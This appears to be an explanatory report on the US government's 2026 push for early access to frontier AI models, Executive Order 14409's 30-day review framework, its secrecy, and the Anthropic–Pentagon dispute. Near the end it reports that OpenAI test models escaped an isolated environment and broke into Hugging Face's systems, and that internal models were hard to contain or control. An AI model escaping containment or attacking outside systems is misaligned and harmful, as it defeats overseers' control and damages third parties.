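# Government priority access to frontier AI models and federal review before government use

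## What is being proposed, and why did it come up in 2026?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Only a few companies make them. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. In 2026 the US government sought access to these companies' new models before other customers, and a say in whether a model is safe enough to use. To get early access, it issued Executive Order 14409 in June, under which developers can volunteer a model to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Defense One, 2026). It sought a say over safety in several ways, including a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments use them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI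 models* revealed that plan in early May.

Five federal bodies matter most in what follows.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, runs unclassified tests of models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. As that title shows, the administration has since renamed it; most of the 2026 debate took place under the older name.
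- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Sean Cairncross heads it.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies defend their networks and can issue directives that bind them. In June it was preparing one on AI-enabled threats, Government Executive (2026) reported.
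- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also in the White House, writes the rules that agencies follow when they buy and use AI.

### Four claims under one name

News reports in 2026 tended to use "vetting" or "access" for four arrangements that differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

Early access means that the government gets a model before the developer releases it to other customers, usually to test it. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. The developer chooses whether to hand over a model, and it still decides when to release it, whatever the testers find.

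Priority access to scarce computing capacity is a separate issue from testing. AI models run on specialised chips, and a model in demand can have more would-be users than the chips can serve. The government may then want its own requests served first, which was the issue in a 2026 dispute over capacity for Anthropic's Mythos model. The company running the model decides how to allocate its computing power, unless a contract or legal order requires it to serve the government first.

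Release review means that the government tests a model before any outside customer gets it. In the strong form, the company cannot launch the model until the government has seen the results and approved the release. If officials cannot hold a model back, the review only gives them early access to test it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described the strong form on 6 May. He wanted new models to reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company can sell it.

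Deployment review concerns only whether public bodies, such as ministries, states or cities, should use a model. Businesses and private users may already have it. The Pentagon-led testing plan is this kind of review. The government decides as a customer, so a model that fails loses public-sector business but stays on the market. Axios's two sources did not say whether a state could use a model against the Pentagon's advice.

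Some of the confusion comes from the word "deployment", which has two meanings. AI companies use it for the launch of a model, so CAISI's "pre-deployment evaluations" are tests before release. Officials also use it for when an agency starts using a model. Headlines added to the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* has "mandatory" in its title, but according to the article, the system some officials wanted would have given the government first access without blocking a commercial launch.

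Some proposals fell between the categories. According to The Daily Signal, some officials wanted companies to submit models for review before release as a condition of winning government contracts. No company would be legally required to submit its models, and those that don't sell to the government would face no review. The condition could still apply widely because the leading developers all want federal business.

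### The Biden order and its repeal

The idea of federal scrutiny of new models predates Mythos. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and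 evading human control by deception.

Until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if its training data were mainly biological sequences. A company whose model exceeded the threshold had to report its training plans and related security measures, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters, in effect the model itself), and how they protected them. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are organised attempts to make a system misbehave, and what it had done in response.

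These were the developer's own tests. The reporting section gave officials no right to run tests themselves and no power to delay a launch. It was even weaker at first, because until federal guidance on red-teaming appeared, a company only had to report the results of relevant tests it had run, and a company that had run few had little to report. Later accounts are often unclear about who ran the tests. Axios, for example, had to correct a May 2026 article that described government-run tests under the Biden order. A release review of the kind Hassett described would have gone much further than that order, and so would the Pentagon plan.

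Government testing of AI models was voluntary under Biden. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the AI Safety Institute, then a new division of the Commerce Department (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which also ended the reporting duty. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and promised that regulation in the name of national security would no longer hold innovators back, MeriTalk reported. At the start of 2026, the federal government could test an unreleased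 model if its developer agreed, but it had given up the only rule that required developers to tell it about such models.

### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reason as the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux,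 which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

Such a model can find security holes for defenders to fix or attackers to exploit. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic provided access through Project Glasswing to eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It said a wider release would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. (From October 2026, security professionals could also apply for tiered access to Anthropic's most capable models, including a later Mythos.) The company also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

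Mythos's lead over other models was debatable. Tom's Hardware cited research by the firm AISLE Security, which found that freely available models could detect many of the flaws used to showcase Mythos. It also cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which judged Mythos the most capable model for cybersecurity tasks but not dramatically better on every evaluation. A smaller lead was hardly more reassuring for policymakers, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, according to Axios, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. One company's decision to hold back its model could give defenders some time, but not much if a competitor reached the same level within a month.

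Anthropic itself chose which companies and agencies could use Mythos, and OpenAI did the same with its own restricted programme, Daybreak, according to a CNBC report reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argued that relying on the judgement of a few chief executives does not amount to a safety regime. She also objected to the alternative then taking shape in Washington, in which intelligence officials would review models under a process that the companies had helped to design.

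The administration was also in the embarrassing position of using a model from a company it had banned. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. By the start of May the NSA had used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software, Tom's Hardware reported, citing the New York Times. White House staff were also drafting guidance that would let other agencies get around the ban.

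### The deliberations of May 2026

In the last week of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for some form of oversight. ONCD held two more meetings, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. The New York Times made the plans public on 4 May. According to its report, which Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* quotes at length, Trump was considering an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials. The group would look at several methods of oversight, including a formal government review similar to one Britain was developing. Under one option, the NSA, ONCD and the director of national intelligence would oversee the review.

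According to the Times's sources, the White House wanted to avoid the political damage of a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI, and to learn whether new models had abilities that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use. These aims call for different arrangements. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skill needs early access, and perhaps a share of capacity, but no power to stop a launch. Preventing an attack may require keeping the model from other people for a while. Some officials favoured giving the government first access without the power to block a release. That would suit agencies that want to use a model's abilities, but would only partly help prevent an attack, because the government would have time to repair its own systems while the developer would decide how exposed everyone else was.

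Factors besides Mythos led to these proposals, although most accounts treat it as the cause and it does explain the urgency. One of Axios's sources said that the Pentagon testing framework was already being developed before Mythos appeared. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) cites two other factors reported by the Times: public anxiety about AI's effects on jobs, energy costs, education and mental health, and concern in both parties in Congress. Personnel had changed too. David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar" and its leading advocate of deregulation, left that post in March, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles took a larger part in AI policy.

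Axios described a split inside the administration between economic and technology advisers, who worried about anything that would complicate the rollout of AI, and national security officials, who worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack. This is roughly right, but some officials' views did not match their jobs. Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had floated the most demanding scheme. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent, at the Treasury, thought the administration was moving too slowly on Mythos and blamed a top White House cyber official.

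Politico's later account, summarised in Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*, fits the evidence better. It put Sacks, still influential after leaving his post, among those who wanted the government not to intervene, so that American companies could compete with China. Hegseth led a group that was also concerned about China, but wanted greater barriers around models like Mythos for fear that China would get the technology. Bessent and Wiles wanted little regulation but thought companies should voluntarily give the government a first look.

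The draft order was close to the Bessent and Wiles position. It would have set up a voluntary framework for the government to see models before release, and assigned security and civilian agencies tasks in using AI to defend federal networks, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Semafor reported that the order would not have created a licensing regime and that OpenAI supported it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but called off the signing after speaking with Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, between the previous evening and that morning.

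Some of Nextgov's sources pointed to a scheduling problem, since several chief executives could not attend. Trump himself said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and mentioned competition with China. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, had wanted. Semafor's sources likewise credited the industry callers, who had found allies among the vice president's staff and at the National Economic Council, Hassett's own office. These accounts make objections to the policy a much more likely reason than scheduling. The opponents objected even though the scheme was voluntary and included no veto.

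One official who favoured the order told reporters, "This isn't canceled, it's postponed," and added that a clause or two might change, according to The Daily Beast. Another said Cairncross was caught between Sacks and Hegseth and was looking for a text that would satisfy the industry and still protect the government.

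## How does the 30-day early-access framework work?

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, twelve days after calling off the signing of an earlier version. Much of the order concerns network defence, including a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 covers the early-access scheme in fewer than 400 words and leaves most of the detail to a "voluntary framework" that officials had 60 days to write. They finished it on time but have kept it secret, so any account of the scheme has to combine a short public text with leaks, a few official remarks and a list of withheld documents.

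### What section 3 provides

The Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA Director) and Homeland Security (acting through the Director of CISA) must jointly develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks used to compare models, and this one is meant to identify models that would be dangerously useful to hackers. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

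The NSA Director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, "as appropriate", others from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the scheme's design but is not listed among those consulted on this determination.

The definition is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet it, though it could have met the one in the Biden order. Unlike Biden's threshold, this one is secret, so a company can't work out alone whether its model is covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a law firm's briefing, advises developers of models with significant cyber skills to expect that they will need to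 ask the government. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them.

There are decent reasons to keep such a test secret. Publishing it would show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could train their models on the test tasks, making the scores nearly meaningless. But a developer that disagrees with a classified result has little evidence to challenge it with. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this complaint soon after the signing. According to Breaking Defense (2026), he pointed out that the NSA applies the label whether or not the developer wants it, and that only handing over access is optional.

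Koopman is right about the label, though it has less effect than his warning might suggest. The NSA can hardly score an unreleased model that its developer won't let it run, so a company that doesn't take part can probably avoid the test until launch. Section 3 also imposes no duty based on the label. The practical risk is that officials, customers or insurers might come to distrust a covered model if its maker had declined the review.

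The framework has to let developers do three things, all optional. They can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". And they can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

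Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which are meant to protect the developer. The requirement on use matters because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a developer might agree to a security test without wanting its model used in an offensive operation. The order doesn't define any of these requirements, and its closing section includes the standard statement that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that wanted to hold officials to the 30 days, or to claim damages for a leak, would need a separate agreement or another law.

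Under the last part of section 3, nothing in the section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the early-access scheme as authority to block a launch. The closing section expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models.

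Section 3 has no provision for alarming test findings. The testers have no duty to report them to the developer or the public and no power to extend the 30 days, and the developer has no duty to fix the problem before launch.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the 30-day window comes before release to other trusted partners, and the public may have to wait much longer. The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, with access before the rest. Latham & Watkins note that the order doesn't define the term. News reports, such as *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), have often described the window as 30 days before public release instead.

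For example, suppose a developer expects to finish a model in early spring 2027 and takes part in every stage.

| Date | What happens | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The developer asks whether the unfinished model is a covered frontier model | None |
| 15 February | The NSA Director determines that it is | None |
| 1 March | The developer gives the government access to a nearly finished version | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
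| 1–30 March | Officials test the model, and agree with the developer on 40 trusted partners | The same 30 days |
| 31 March | The partners get the model and start looking for flaws in their software | None |
| 30 June | The developer releases the model to everyone | None |

In this example, the public gets the model 121 days after the government does. The early-access window takes up 30 of those days and the partner stage the other 91. With a two-week partner stage, general release would have come on 14 April, 44 days after the handover. The order allows either schedule. It would also allow a government window of only five days, since 30 is a maximum.

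In March, officials can learn what the model is capable of and perhaps prepare their own networks, but banks, software companies and utilities can begin their repairs only on 31 March. For them, the length of the partner stage matters most, and section 3 doesn't guarantee them a minimum. It also sets no maximum to protect the developer, so a partner stage could in principle last indefinitely. If the order had covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners from 7 April 2026, the government's window could have opened on 8 March, even though no public release was planned.

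The order also does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage and sells to everyone on the same day. The 30 days would then most naturally end at the public launch, which may explain why so many accounts describe the window that way.

### From 90 days to 30

The scheme was already voluntary in the May draft, and Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the NSA might handle the classified testing. According to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, the May draft gave the government a 90-day window, and the cut to 30 days was the most substantial change in the signed version. Industry had asked for 14 days.

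The shorter window makes sense for a voluntary scheme. OpenAI was only about a month behind Anthropic that spring, so a developer that volunteered for a 90-day review could have lost its whole lead to a competitor that didn't, which would have been a good reason to stay out. However, the shorter window leaves less time for testing. An agency can run a prepared set of tests in 30 days, but may struggle to follow up an unexpected result or check whether the developer's fix works.

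Officials seem to have been working on the legal basis at the same time. The government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page draft of the order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The draft contains a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do. The draft remains secret, so it is unclear whether the lawyers asked for the clause on licensing or for other changes.

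### The framework of August 2026

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. On Monday 3 August the White House said that it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, which was proper because the order required officials to design the framework "with AI developers". An official said that talks were under way with "many more" companies. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details on the morning of the briefing, 4 August. They had probably read a draft but not the final version.

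Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended that briefing. Most of what the public knows comes from people who were there or heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
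- During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, rather than a single office.
- Companies should preferably submit models that are close to public release, not early versions.

If this is accurate, the framework differs from the order in two important ways. The order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, while "national security risks" could include much else, such as weapons expertise. The order also doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, whereas the framework covers only closed ones. The reported definition is vague enough that two companies with similar models could disagree about whether theirs qualified. Theresa Payton, a White House technology chief under George W. Bush, said that nobody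 had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Some people who heard about the briefing thought it offered little guidance, while others said that the framework was meant to change with the technology.

The preference for nearly finished models means that testers examine something close to what customers will get, rather than a version with months of training left. But it also means that they find any problems after the developer has announced release dates and promised the model to customers, when a serious fix would be most expensive.

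The NSA wants more than this definition covers. Later in August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. By "access" he could have meant using a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government system or testing a model before release. A separate national security directive, also from June, told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, so Kosiba may have been talking about the NSA's wish to use AI at least as much as its duty to test it.

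It is difficult to tell how far the framework has been put into practice. Developers were already giving models to the government before it existed. Forlini reports that Google did so with its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. In August, Defense One found no proof that the framework was fully operational. The best later evidence is indirect and comes from a lawsuit over the framework's secrecy.

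### The dispute over secrecy

The White House never planned to publish the framework, according to three sources cited in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders could not learn who the trusted partners were or whether any foreign government might be one. Britain did not respond to Axios's questions about this, and the European Union declined to comment. Administration officials nevertheless told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

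Mitchell reported that people defending the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. Neither is a persuasive reason to keep the whole framework secret. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding "how the program works". The order supports this distinction, because it requires the benchmarking process to be classified but not the framework. As for the document still evolving, agencies regularly publish rules that they later revise.

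Secrecy also works against the scheme, which depends on companies volunteering. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the programme. The companies at the briefing already had teams dealing with government testers, so a newer developer with one very capable model would need a written explanation more than they would.

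Five Democratic senators had raised a wider set of concerns on 3 August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues, 2026) supported action against real security risks but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". Their main examples were the export-control action against Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to limit the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. They argued that customers who feared losing an American model overnight would plan around that risk, and that some would choose Chinese models instead. As evidence, they cited the share price of one Chinese AI developer, which roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension. This evidence is suggestive at best, since share prices reflect what investors expect and customers may act differently.

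The letter's nine questions are more useful, because they amount to a list of what a working review process would have to settle. The senators asked for:

- the standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and the criteria for lifting a restriction
- the legal authority for restrictions, and for any changes to a model that officials demand, formally or informally
- the names of the agencies and officials who decide
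- the role, if any, of independent experts
- the notice, evidence and appeal rights of an affected company
- the steps to protect existing users from disruption, and an assessment of whether the policy helps Chinese competitors.

The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Section 3 answers the question of who decides, at least for the "covered" label. It includes no appeal process or standard for restrictions, which fits a scheme that supposedly restricts nothing, but the senators argued that restrictions were happening anyway.

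Pressure to publish the framework continued in September. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, praised the administration's efforts on AI and asked for the framework's release. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

Meanwhile Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued ONCD, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office to enforce the request. Presenting the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order gives officials no such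 choice, but the framework might show whether the scheme works differently in practice. While the framework remains secret, the accusation is hard to prove or rebut.

In response to the suit, the government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), though the AI researcher Gary Marcus added that the framework had been "very partly" revealed. The parties also reached an agreement that month. But on 30 October, ONCD refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

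ONCD sent an index describing each withheld record with its refusal. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI disputes, summarises the index. The government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The grounds for withholding it include the national security exemption, which applies to classified information. This is a little odd, because the official who defended the secrecy in August had told Axios that the government need not "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified.

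Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". They run from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest predate the framework by five weeks and probably concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government let a set of trusted partners use again on 26 June. The later ones are the best public sign that the partner stage was used after the framework was finished. The index also indicates that officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted to ONCD. If so, developers propose partners from among their own customers and the government clears them, which is a narrower kind of "collaboration" than the order might suggest. An organisation that needed the model for defence but wasn't already a customer could be left out.

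By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds were valid.

### What the window misses

The largest group that the framework deliberately leaves out is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Axios reported that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. According to Mitchell, officials told companies that the framework might include open models later.

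The technical case for exempting open-weight models is weak. If a problem emerges after launch, a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove any safeguards from those copies. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability, and a developer can still give the government 30 days of access before publishing the weights. It could also give partners early access, though it would have to trust every partner not to leak the weights.

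The administration's reasons seem to be commercial and strategic. On the day of the briefing, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The chief executive of Nvidia, a leading developer of open models, was in Washington the week before to meet Trump and Lutnick, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced the decision.

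Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release strong open models, but they were never likely to volunteer them to the NSA. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An early-access scheme for American open models would not close that gap, but it would cover the models that the government most wants the world to adopt. The NSA can also download a Chinese model after release and test it without anyone's permission.

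A closed model can also go untested if its developer declines to take part, or if it falls below the undisclosed threshold and improves later. The order describes no further test when a company updates a released model or loosens its safeguards, or when users bypass them.

The framework also leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally. The 30 days run before a planned release to partners, so if the company plans no release, the period never starts, however capable the model is. A developer may still ask whether such a model is covered, since section 3 extends to models "under development", but it has little reason to. The request to submit nearly finished models makes developers even less likely to ask.

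Internal models became a more pressing issue in November, when Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 24 November 2026). Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also take the most capable models out of the early-access scheme, because they would have no release date to count back from.

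A model can cause harm outside its developer's systems before it is released. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with their safeguards loosened, in what should have been an isolated environment. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, Mitchell reported. A government review before launch can't prevent an accident during the developer's own tests unless officials get access much earlier or set rules for how companies test.

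The administration has so far left this to the companies. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge to adopt internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the heads of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for its four main goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Auditors inside a company could see a model long before anyone planned to release it, which the early-access window does not allow. But the companies will choose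 the auditors, and the pledge is not legally binding.

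## Can the government put its own use of a model first?

The 30-day window lets the government see a model early, but it doesn't entitle agencies to any of the computing power that runs it. The White House and Anthropic had a separate dispute over computing power in late April 2026, about five weeks before Trump signed the order, when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to more companies.

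### The dispute over Mythos

About 50 organisations, including the NSA, had access to Mythos at the time. Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies, for a total of about 120. Officials opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They said they feared that someone would misuse the model and doubted that Anthropic could serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own service.

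David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but it would take time to come online.

According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking with the government about bringing in more organisations. Neither side gave figures to support its position. The Next Web noted that Anthropic was considering a huge fundraising round, partly to pay for running Mythos at scale. This is consistent with the company's reply, since it could have had enough chips for 120 selected organisations but far too few for a general launch.

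The security concern had better public evidence behind it. A few members of a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, and more customers would mean more accounts to protect. But the breach happened when very few organisations had the model, so capping the number at 50 would not have fixed whatever went wrong.

News reports described the White House as opposing, rejecting or blocking the expansion. "Blocking" suggests a legal power, but neither The Next Web nor The Decoder mentions a legal order, and Anthropic's statement suggests that negotiations were continuing. The company still had good reason to take the objection seriously, because it was trying to repair its relations with the administration.

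### Why agencies wanted a blacklisted company's model

The administration's ban on Anthropic's products was then two months old. The dispute behind it began in January, when Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. That conflicted with the limits on weapons and surveillance in Anthropic's existing contract, which the Pentagon had accepted, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Pentagon could not easily end the relationship, because the only AI model then in its classified systems was Anthropic's Claude. "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defence official said in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

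Anthropic refused to drop the limits, and on 27 February Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the department found replacements. Anthropic argued in court that this requirement contradicted the designation. A phase-out is normal when an agency changes suppliers, but it's harder to explain when the agency says the supplier is an urgent danger.

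Mythos appeared during those six months. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, the NSA was soon using it despite the designation, and one source said use of the model was spreading within the Pentagon.

Civilian agencies had their own reasons to want Mythos. The Energy and Treasury departments, which help protect the electric grid and the financial system, could use it to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance would hardly affect such work. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an administration official as saying that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic.

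This demand led the White House to draft guidance for getting around the ban. Staff held "table reads" of possible wording with companies in the same week that the White House objected to the Mythos expansion. According to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, the guidance could have reversed an OMB directive against using Anthropic, and one source called it a way to "save face and bring em back in". The NSA had Anthropic's best model, but much of the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was still running Claude under its old contract terms and was not receiving the latest updates.

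### The designation in court

Each side could claim a victory because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The case over the second designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

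The majority found it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow certain military uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

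The Pentagon's concern about reliability is a good reason to buy from someone else, whichever reading of the law is correct. But a designation also restricts what the Pentagon's other contractors can buy.

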